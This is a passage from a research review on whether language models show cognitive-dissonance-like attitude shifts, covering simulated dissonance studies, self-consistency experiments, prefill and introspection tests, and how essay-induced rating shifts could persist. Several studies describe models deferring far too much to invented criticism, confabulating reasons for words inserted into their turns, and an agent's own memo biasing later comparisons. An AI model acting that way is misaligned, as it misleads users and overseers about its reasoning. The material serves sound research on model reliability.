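The characters took part in three experiments, with 50 simulations per condition. In the first, modelled on a 1956 study by Jack Brehm, they rated consumer products, chose one of two to keep, and rated them again. People in such studies tend to like the chosen product more afterwards, especially if the choice was hard. The second was Festinger and Carlsmith's peg-turning experiment, with payments of $5 and $200 instead of $1 and $20. The third came from a 1975 study in which people learned that they had to eat a dead earthworm, waited ten minutes, and then unexpectedly got the option of measuring the worm instead. Most still ate it, as though they had persuaded themselves to accept the task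 while they waited.

| Result | Original study | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen product, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen product, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of pegs (−5 to +5), small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
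| Enjoyment of pegs, control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to have to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm after a choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

All three scripted versions reproduced the main pattern of each experiment. Matyas and colleagues' own results for the peg-turning task contradict their statement that the Minimal characters showed no attitude change. Minimal characters who had agreed to call the task enjoyable rated it 0.75 points higher than the control group when they received $5 and 0.93 points higher when they received $200. The standard error of each difference is only about 0.18, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The Festinger characters' increase for $5 was no larger, at 0.70 points.

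The Minimal characters did not show the payment effect that Festinger's theory predicts. Their rating should have been higher after the smaller payment, but it was slightly lower. They shifted towards what they had said, regardless of how good a reason they had for saying it. Carry-over would produce this, especially as the paid characters' memories, unlike the control characters', contained the words "enjoyable and interesting". Gemma 2 therefore showed the counterpart of an essay effect but not of a choice effect.

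### How much the researchers had to add

The scripted characters' success is weak evidence for any of the theories, because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the simulations until the known effects appeared. They openly present this adjustment as part of the method, since it reveals conditions the original theories left unstated. The adjustment also shows that Gemma 2 was far from producing the effects by itself.

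At first, many characters did not find the peg task boring and treated it as meditation or a challenge to their concentration. The researchers had to insert a memory of finding it "tedious and somewhat boring", and the experimenter had to explain that the task did not test any skill. Characters then lied to the next participant because they felt sorry for the stressed experimenter, so they had a good reason to lie regardless of the payment. To make the payment matter, the researchers repeatedly told the characters that $5 was very little and $200 was generous. The Festinger version also included a reminder that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which is close to writing the expected result into the instructions.

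The other experiments needed similar adjustments. Characters rejected products over worries about surveillance or capitalism, so the researchers redefined desirability as "net usefulness" and gave the characters a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study. Some characters objected to eating the worm on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, and others welcomed it as an adventure.

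Self-affirmation was the hardest effect to reproduce. Steele's theory predicts that writing about a personal value reduces attitude change, but in the first simulations it increased it, apparently because the characters' values made the experiments seem more objectionable. The researchers eventually obtained the expected reduction by choosing values that justified the task, such as helpfulness for the peg-turning experiment. Only the Aronson characters also showed the reduction with values unrelated to the task.

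Gemma 2 did imitate people in these simulations, giving its characters recognisably modern opinions about work, consumerism and animals without being prompted to. But it did not spontaneously give them the specific reactions that dissonance theory predicts, which is evidence against both versions of the imitation account, at least for this model. Gemma 2 had almost certainly learned about the peg-turning experiment, one of the best known in psychology. Yet neither that knowledge nor its training on ordinary human writing led the Minimal characters to respond to payment as Festinger's students had.

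The comparison was not entirely fair, though, because the researchers tuned the experiments to make the scripted characters behave as expected and used the Minimal ones only for comparison. With equal effort on the Minimal characters, or with a larger model, the experiment might have worked without a script.

The simulations also differ from the GPT-4o studies in whose attitude the model gives. Gemma 2 had to predict, in the third person, how a character called Priya would feel about the pegs, given her age, memories and circumstances. It could use anything it knew about people, including the psychology of dissonance, without taking on any of those feelings. GPT-4o had to give its own view of Putin, as an assistant trained to be helpful and careful about politics. Playing a person should if anything make it easier to imitate human dissonance, so Gemma 2's failure to do so is somewhat surprising.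 But this failure does not show that GPT-4o's choice effect came from something other than imitation, because the models differ and no simulator experiment had the characters write an essay, either freely or under orders.

Matyas and colleagues say that they use a model to build and examine theories, whereas Lehr and colleagues treat the model as a "found object" whose behaviour needs explaining.

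### Familiar wording with a different meaning

Models often give human-like answers to published psychology questions, but they may not answer new questions as people do. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. They rewrote each scenario to change its meaning while keeping most of its words. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him".

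The 374 human participants rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets, ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
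|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

All four models' ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios and much less on the reworded ones. People's average rating of the man who cut off the elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when the purpose was a shave, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted ones, but GPT-4o-mini gave both strongly approving ratings.

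Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. The correlations fell partly because people rated the reworded scenarios closer to the middle of the scale, and a narrower range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. The changes in ratings avoid this problem and still show that the models reacted far less than people did. The weakness may shrink in better models. Llama 3.1 and Centaur reacted more than the two GPT models, and all four are old.

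For the essay experiment, the study mainly implies that GPT-4o's resemblance to people in a well-known procedure is not evidence that it would resemble them in an unfamiliar one. The result is not evidence for the literature over ordinary behaviour as the source of the resemblance, because a model that relied on familiar wording could have learned that wording from either. The result is also in some tension with the choice effect, because in the GPT-4o studies the model did respond to a difference in meaning between two requests on much the same subject. Those requests, however, differed by whole sentences, not a single letter.

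### Naming the experiment and disguising it

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows an experiment is to ask it. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) describes a project to use simulated participants to replicate 133 published findings about media. Beforehand, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about the original papers, assuming that a correct answer made it more likely that the model had seen the paper in training. Knowledge of psychological questionnaires seems widespread. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could recall the items of four common questionnaires, understood how to score them and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

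Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised the text of an experiment. The *Centaur* (2024) paper measured how quickly each experiment's prompt became predictable to the model, since memorised text becomes easy to predict after a few words. It found no sign of memorisation. But this kind of test can't rule out imitation of the literature, because a model can know that attitudes shift more after a free choice without having memorised any particular text.

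A model may also know about an experiment without that knowledge affecting its answers. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by varying the prompt's framing and the task separately. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the task as routine. The task was either the textbook version or one with the same structure and invented content. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

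| Effect | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a group that is plainly wrong | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | about 37% |
| Preferring the safe option more when the prompt describes outcomes as gains rather than losses | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Moving an estimate towards a suggested number (0 = ignores it, 1 = repeats it) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
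| Continuing a failing project because of money already spent | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

Naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to more than twice the human rate. The model sometimes stated the right answer and then explained that it was following the group. This might be what imitation of the literature looks like at its most blatant, and it shows that such imitation can exceed the human effect. The effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses also depended on naming the experiment, and was larger with invented content than with the textbook problem. A model can therefore apply a learned finding to new material, so a choice effect in a disguised essay experiment would not completely rule out imitation of the literature.

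Bose found essentially no conformity and no effect of gains and losses when the prompt used the textbook procedure without naming it. This is the closest comparison for GPT-4o, because Lehr and colleagues never mentioned dissonance to the model. If the same held for dissonance, familiar structure alone would not have led GPT-4o to imitate the textbook result. This is only weak evidence against imitation of the literature, because Bose did not test dissonance and ran most of the experiments on a single model. Models also differ in how they react to the label, since the two Llama models in the conformity experiment barely conformed even when the prompt named conformity.

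Naming an experiment is an ambiguous manipulation, because the phrase "conformity experiment" might make a model recall what participants did or might act as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving some tasks the wrong name to separate these possibilities, but did not run that test. Names can also affect whether a model answers at all. In a fifth experiment, on favouring one's own group, naming the study raised refusals from 14% to 24% for the textbook groups and lowered them from 19% to 10% for invented ones. An essay experiment about a politician could easily have the same problem.

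Nobody seems to have applied these tests to the essay experiment. A researcher could show a model the two requests about Putin, ask which experiment they resemble and what result to expect, and see whether models that recognise the experiment show larger choice effects. A disguised version might ask for a brochure praising or criticising the mayor of an invented town, and either let the model choose the side or say that a client's contract fixes it. The researcher could also test the effect of the label by describing the task as a dissonance experiment in some prompts and as a study of writing style in others.

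### Models that have not read Festinger

Removing the literature from a model's training would be more decisive than disguising the experiment. One drastic way to do this is to train only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers and case law. Festinger's theory appeared 26 years after that cut-off, so a choice effect in talkie could hardly come from descriptions of dissonance experiments. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several other historical models, with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1913, but all are smaller.

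Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. An experimenter could give both models essays about a politician of the 1920s and compare the choice effects. If both models showed one, ordinary writing would be enough to produce it. If only the modern twin did, the psychology literature would be a more likely source, although web text differs from old books in many other ways. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) stresses that a historical model is not like a person sampled from the past, partly because surviving documents poorly represent everyday speech. If people mostly reveal their changes of mind in casual writing, talkie might lack a choice effect for that reason alone.

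The comparison would also have practical problems. The filter for removing later documents missed some, so talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues turned it into a chatbot using etiquette manuals and similar old books, but they also used recent Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which could have introduced modern habits of conversation. The twin, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists as a base model, has no chat training. A clean comparison would therefore use both base models, with the request, essay and rating questions laid out as a document for the model to continue. If neither showed a choice effect, we could conclude little about GPT-4o, which is far more capable.

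A closer test would keep modern web text and remove only writing about dissonance and related theories before training. This would be hard, because the ideas also appear in self-help books, journalism and everyday conversation. It would be easier to add text, by training an existing model further on invented papers reporting that people change their attitudes more when they are ordered to write an essay than when they choose to. If the model's own choice effect then reversed in an essay experiment that never mentioned those papers, this would show that descriptions of experiments can shape a model's ratings. GPT-4o might still have acquired its choice effect in another way.

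## Whether models stay consistent with what they have said

An essay might also shift a model's ratings through self-consistency pressure, the tendency of a model to keep later answers in line with its earlier output because the model produced it. This leads to much the same behaviour as context carry-over, and the two can be distinguished only by keeping the text the same and changing its apparent author. If the text has more influence when the model treats it as its own, the extra influence is self-consistency pressure.

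A text can count as the model's own because the model generated it, because it appears under the assistant's role tag, or because the prompt attributes it to the model. These conditions normally occur together, but an experimenter can separate them, and models don't respond to all of them equally.

### Where the pressure could come from

A model can learn consistency from ordinary text. When two politicians debate taxes, each one's next remark depends more on their own earlier remarks than on their opponent's. To predict such transcripts well, a model has to give extra weight to the same speaker's earlier lines. When it later writes the assistant's lines, the same weighting would keep each answer consistent with the assistant's previous ones. If this were the only source of consistency, the model would keep a simulated user just as consistent as the assistant.

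Chat training could make the assistant more likely to stay consistent with its own earlier statements. Developers usually train a chat model only on the assistant's turns, and human raters would probably mark down an assistant that contradicted itself. The training text may also contain few examples of writers correcting themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often left errors uncorrected in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across what *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes as 14 open-source, non-reasoning models. The models could correct these errors but rarely produced the phrases that begin a correction, such as "wait".

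Chat training also changes how confidently a model continues its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-word predictions, which is zero when a model is certain of the next word and rises as the probability spreads over more words. They gave five chat models their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has had no chat training, showed no such difference. In OLMo-3 32B, the difference was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after the first stage of chat training, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to text outside that turn.

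G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to how surprising the text is to the model. A model's own text contains few words to which it assigned low probability, and unsurprising text makes its next predictions more confident. When they artificially strengthened the model's internal representation of surprise, the entropy of its predictions rose, meaning that they became less confident. A model can therefore respond differently to its own text just because the text is predictable, without representing itself as the author.

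A model might also become more certain of its rating after writing a pro-Putin essay without rating Putin any higher, so lower entropy doesn't by itself show agreement. The entropy result doesn't explain the choice effect either, because GPT-4o wrote the essays in Study 2 both when it was given a choice and when it was ordered to.

### Sticking to a first answer

The clearest evidence of self-consistency pressure comes from factual questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question, offered advice attributed to another language model, which the researchers had invented, and asked for a final answer. The researchers varied whether the advice agreed with the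 first answer, opposed it or was blank, and they varied the adviser's stated accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%.

They also varied whether the second prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Human participants would remember their answer in either case, but a language model has no record of an answer missing from its context window. The researchers could therefore see how the model responded without an earlier answer to stay consistent with.

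Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Final answer differed from the first (%) | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o, blank advice | 35.2 | 0.7 |
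| GPT-4o, opposing advice | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview, all advice | 42.6 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer credited to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

All three models in the table kept their first answer more often when they could see it, and so did the larger Gemma 3 27B. But a model that picks the same option with a probability of 0.8 on each attempt will contradict itself on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions by chance alone, so the figures for hidden answers don't measure open-mindedness. Some of the consistency in the right-hand column could be because the visible answer stopped the model from choosing at random again.

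The model's confidence is harder to explain this way. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy. When the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in that answer was almost exactly right. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had received no new information about the city.

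Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so it was clearly processing the question again. This rules out blind copying, but a model may still rely on a visible answer when the question is hard, as the latitude questions were.

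Another possibility was that text in the context window outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. To test this, they put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context window too. The model still changed its answer only 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the most relevant experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. Seeing the answer then made no significant difference (33.2% compared with 31.3%). If the bias came from the answer's presence alone, seeing it should still have had an effect. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than from anchoring on any earlier answer.

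However, besides attributing the answer to another model, the new prompt described that model's accuracy as unknown. The original prompt included no such warning about the model's own answer. An answer of unknown quality is easy to disregard, whoever gave it. A better control would describe both sources the same way, for example by stating that the other model is exactly as accurate as the one answering.

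### Overreacting to criticism

The same experiments also found too little consistency. When advice opposed the first answer, the models lost far more confidence in it than the advice justified. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. A drop of that size in the example would leave it at about 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right influence, at 1.10 times the correct amount. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose opinion is worthless, could make Gemma switch more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

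Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o, the model in the Putin studies. Seeing its own answer almost completely stopped GPT-4o from changing it when nobody disagreed, but made little difference once somebody did. GPT-4o then changed its answer 83.8% of the time when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden, rates so high that there may have been little room for a difference.

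Nobody disagreed with GPT-4o in the Putin studies, so pressure to stay consistent could have contributed to the shift there even if a single objection would overcome it. An experimenter could test this by having the user criticise the essay before asking about Putin. The criticism would also affect the ratings directly, so a control group would need to see the same criticism of an essay by someone else.

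### Telling its own words from inserted ones

A model can give its own words extra weight only if something identifies them as its own. Role tags can do this, but an experimenter can put text the model didn't write under the assistant's tag to test whether the model has other information about who wrote it.

Models do badly when researchers show them a text in isolation and ask who wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that ten models were close to chance at naming which of the ten had written a passage, and that most of them rarely claimed a text as their own. But in a fresh conversation the model has no record of writing anything. *AwarenessBench* (2026) points out that such a task tests whether the model can infer authorship from regularities in the text, not whether it can recall writing it. GPT-4o, by contrast, still had the conversation in which it wrote the essay in its context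 window.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied how Claude models respond to text inserted into their answers within a single conversation. He asked the models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind. He then prefilled the answer, writing a random word such as "bread" as the assistant's reply. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

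Models could recognize that an inserted word was unintended by noticing that it didn't fit the sentence, as any reader might. To test whether they also use a trace of what they had been about to say, Lindsey added a pattern associated with the inserted word to the model's internal activity before the word appeared. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Neither adding the pattern for an unrelated word nor adding the right pattern after the inserted word had the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare its output with an earlier internal state, at least some of the time.

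The effect appeared across 50 pairs of sentences and words and was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey describes such abilities as unreliable in most of his experiments. He used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and models never encounter artificially added patterns in training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a more limited result from a related test in open models, which could detect that something had interfered with their activity but could not reliably identify what it was. A single odd word is also much easier to disown than a competent essay on a subject the user has just requested.

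Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used longer insertions that contradicted a model's preferences. They began with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text into the assistant's turn, arguing for the option the model had not chosen. In one version, the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, and the user then asked for a final choice.

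When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never denied writing its own text. When the researchers prompted it more strongly, it detected up to 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But when they only asked models to continue a conversation that contained replaced turns, almost no model ever mentioned the replacements.

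Denying authorship of a text was largely separate from resisting its influence. When Wang and colleagues supplied the opening words of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 went along with the inserted position in 28% of trials and then correctly denied having written those words. This fits carry-over, which predicts that text can influence the model even when the model does not claim it. When they inserted a complete earlier answer, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials while still claiming the contrary answer as its own.

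The separation is less clear than it looks, because the question about authorship came after the final choice. Some process in the model might have treated the text as foreign during the choice without affecting the later report. G. and Lindsey found that treating text as foreign and reporting it as foreign can involve different processes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the comparison behind an explicit report of prefilled text happened just before the report and did not use the representation of surprise that affects entropy.

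### From factual answers to essays

These experiments suggest that authorship probably matters to language models at least sometimes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when the user presented it. The difference was usually largest when the models had actually produced the work. Merely telling a model that it had written the work had little effect.

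This is compatible with the shifts that Cummins and colleagues found when the user supplied the essay, because the model writing the essay itself could increase the shift without being necessary for it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how far GPT-4o's ratings shift when the same essay comes from the model and when it comes from the user.

The factual experiments can't fill this gap, because defending an answer is different from changing an evaluation. In Kumaran and colleagues' task, the model's first answer was a sincere attempt at the question it later had to answer again, so staying consistent meant repeating one letter. GPT-4o never rated Putin in its essay, so to be consistent it had to work out which rating would fit, and it stopped well short of the rating the essay implied. GPT-4o had also written the essay on request, which is a good reason not to treat the essay as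 an answer the model has to defend.

A similar effect may therefore occur with the essays, but its size can't be inferred from this result. The same method could be used to test for it. An experimenter could leave GPT-4o's essay in place and tell the model, before asking for ratings, that another model of equal ability had written it. If the shift in ratings became smaller, authorship would have contributed to it. With an open model, researchers could also adapt Lindsey's method by adding an internal pattern that makes an inserted essay seem intended to the model, then checking whether its ratings follow the essay more closely.

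Explaining the choice effect by self-consistency pressure also requires an extra assumption. GPT-4o generated the essay under the assistant's tag both when it was given a choice and when it was ordered to write. The pressure could differ between the two conditions only if the model treated an ordered essay as less its own. That is possible, but no experiment described here varied whether the model had written its earlier text willingly.

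### Consistent behaviour and a motive for consistency

Kumaran and colleagues' phrase "drive for self-consistency" could describe a pattern of behaviour or a motive. Behaviour is consistent if later answers match earlier ones more closely than they otherwise would. A motive to reduce conflict also requires the contradiction itself to produce some internal state that pushes the model towards removing it. Festinger's and Aronson's theories both need something like this, whether the conflict is with an attitude or with a person's view of themselves.

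Kumaran and colleagues also offer an explanation that needs no such motive. A visible answer can stand in for the evidence that led to it. Someone who finds a note in their own handwriting saying "turn left at the church" will probably turn left, because they assume they had a reason for writing it. They don't need to feel uncomfortable about turning right. This explanation is close to Bem's self-perception theory.

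Their results fit this explanation better than a motive to reduce conflict. Seeing its first answer made GPT-4o keep that answer and become more confident in it, even when the advice was blank and so could not conflict with it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an inserted answer contradicted a stable preference, and Claude Opus 4.5 often left the contradiction unresolved. For example, it chose indie games after an earlier turn in favour of blockbusters, then claimed both statements as its own. A strong motive to avoid contradicting itself should have made it stay with the earlier answer, disown it or explain the change. This finding covers only one model and trivial preferences, and people also contradict themselves without noticing.

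Evidence for a motive would have to show that the conflict causes the shift. One way to test this is to relieve the conflict in some other way and see whether the ratings stop shifting. A disclaimer such as "I don't endorse this essay" wouldn't be a suitable way to do this, because it would itself carry over into the ratings. The relief would have to come from something unrelated to Putin, like the affirmation of a personal value in Steele's experiments with people. If such a task reduced the shift after an essay that contradicted the model's stated attitude but not after one that agreed with it, that would be hard to explain by carry-over.

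Another approach is to look inside the model for a state that grows stronger as the essay departs further from the attitude the model stated beforehand. Researchers would then have to suppress that state, without removing the essay or impairing the model's ability to describe it, and show that the ratings no longer shifted. Strengthening the state should increase the shift. G. and Lindsey did roughly this for surprise, but surprise at an unexpected word differs from conflict between two opinions, and strengthening it made the model less certain, not more consistent. Even a successful experiment would show only that the state works like a motive, not that the model feels discomfort.

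## How far the shift reaches: newer models, firmer beliefs and lasting values

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shift towards the views in the essays it writes. Whatever the cause, the importance of this shift depends on how long it lasts and what else changes with it. A rating of 5 instead of 4 for one user matters little. The shift would be more serious if the model kept favouring Putin in conversations with other people, or if its actions changed too.

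### Ratings, dispositions and values

A rating is an answer in one conversation. A disposition is a tendency that recurs across fresh conversations, and a value is a disposition that also guides action, even in tasks where nobody asks about it. For example, a model might tell a user that honesty is very important. If it does so in hundreds of new conversations, it has a disposition to endorse honesty. It makes sense to say the model values honesty only if it also reports mistakes it could hide.

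A single answer is poor evidence of a model's disposition. In the Harvard Gazette, Banaji recalled asking ChatGPT about its implicit biases, and it replied "I am a white male". When she asked again a month later, it produced several paragraphs condemning bias. She compared this to a child who has learned not to say something aloud but may still think it. That is possible, but the reply might also vary from one conversation to the next, or OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

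Asking a question many times gives a better picture of how stable a model's answers are. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, Prestes (2026) repeatedly put 21 questions about topics such as identity, memory and morality to five small open models, each time in a conversation with no history. He calls the stability of their self-descriptions "conditional and fragile", partly because it depended on how much randomness the software allowed when choosing words. Ten people also judged whether pairs of answers were consistent. Similarity in wording predicted their judgments poorly, and an automatic test for contradictions predicted them much better. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o.

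The essay experiments measured GPT-4o's ratings without changing its parameters, and a new conversation began without the essay. The probability of each answer when nothing precedes the question, which Geng and colleagues write as p(y | x, ∅), was therefore the same before and after GPT-4o wrote about Putin. An experimenter would have to contact students again a month later to learn whether their new attitude had lasted, but the way GPT-4o works implies that its shift ends with the conversation unless something carries the essay or its effects into later ones.

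The experiments used hundreds of fresh conversations, so they did establish another kind of disposition, which is that GPT-4o tends to rate Putin in line with whatever essay it has just written. This tendency shows how easily the model's ratings move, and it is compatible with almost any settled opinion of Putin, or with none.

### How a shift could outlast the conversation

Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory for Study 1, along with the "improve the model for everyone" setting, which lets OpenAI use conversations for training. Either feature could let an essay affect later conversations. A shift could also last within a single long conversation.

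Long conversations are common when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose a manager tells an agent to write a memo in favour of one supplier, and later asks it to compare all the bids. The memo is still in the context window and could bias the comparison towards that supplier. Geng and colleagues found that the models' choices kept changing as a persuasive conversation grew longer, so the effect may extend beyond stated opinions. When the window fills up, agent software may replace the older text with a summary. If the summary records the recommendation but omits the manager's order, the agent would lose the best reason to discount the recommendation.

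A product with stored memory saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into later ones. The effect would depend heavily on what the notes contain. "The user needed a pro-Putin essay" might lead the model to infer that the user likes Putin, which is demand inference. "The assistant argued that Putin is a good leader" could instead produce self-consistency pressure. An experimenter could have the model write an essay with memory switched on, ask for the ratings in a new conversation, and read the saved notes to see what had carried over.

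Training on a model's own output is the only one of these routes that changes its parameters. If the training examples included the whole conversation, the model would mainly learn to write such essays on request and give matching ratings afterwards. If the developer kept the question and the rating but cut the essay, training would push p(y | x, ∅) towards p(y | x, c), where c includes the essay, so the model would tend to give the shifted rating in every new conversation.

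Even so, shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. The pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays in Study 1 shifted GPT-4o's ratings by nearly equal amounts, so training on equal numbers of both would barely change the average. A lasting shift would require mostly one-sided requests, or a developer who selected one side's answers. Nobody seems to have measured any of these routes after an essay experiment, so the size of any lasting shift is unclear.

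### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the essay experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Cummins and colleagues used GPT-4o again. Matyas and colleagues published their simulations in 2026, but they used the older Gemma 2 and no essays. It is therefore unknown how newer models would rate Putin after writing about him, and the available evidence comes from other tasks.

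The most useful comparison is *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, which tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the same material. In each conversation, the model read a simplified version of one of six real Polish criminal cases, with one part that suggested guilt and another that suggested innocence. It then rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The researchers varied which part came last and, in half of the conversations on average, also asked for a rating after the first part. Each model completed 720 conversations. The human figures come from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

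| Average final rating of guilt (1–10) | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

The order of the evidence should not matter, because Bayes' rule gives the same probability of guilt whichever part comes first. GPT-4o's gap between the two orders was larger than people's when it gave one rating and about the same when it gave two. GPT-5.2's gap was between a fifth and a third of GPT-4o's and smaller than people's in both conditions, but it was still statistically significant overall. Reducing the randomness in the models' answers barely changed either model's pattern.

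The intermediate rating is also a small test of self-consistency. Asking GPT-4o for one raised its final rating by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and by 1.27 when it came last. In the second case, GPT-4o gave its intermediate rating after seeing only the exonerating part, so that rating was presumably low. If GPT-4o had been trying to stay close to that earlier answer, asking for it should have lowered the final rating. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* suggests asking a neutral question at that point instead, to see whether responding twice is enough to have the same effect.

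A model that gives less extra weight to recent text may also show a smaller essay effect, because the essay comes just before the rating. But evidence in a criminal case is supposed to affect the verdict, and only its order is irrelevant, whereas Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the essay entirely. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after debates, so newer models are not stable in every setting. The legal study also did not vary who wrote the evidence or offer the model a choice, so it does not test the choice effect.

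Newer models can be very consistent when a rule determines the answer. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* compared human participants with GPT-5 playing matched characters. Both estimated the chance that Donald Trump would win a given state and the chance that Joe Biden would, which should add up to 1. People's totals were off by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. No such rule determines how to rate a politician's leadership, so the result doesn't suggest that GPT-5's opinion of Putin would be equally stable.

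### Firmer beliefs

Putin's leadership is a matter of judgment, and GPT-4o's ratings after the control essay were close to neutral. A model's ratings might shift much less on a question with a well-established answer. Qi and Lerman (2026) tested this in *Confident but Conflicted* with 12 health claims. Four were clearly false, such as the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four were broadly reasonable but worded in absolute terms, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day brings "zero additional" benefit over about 7,500.

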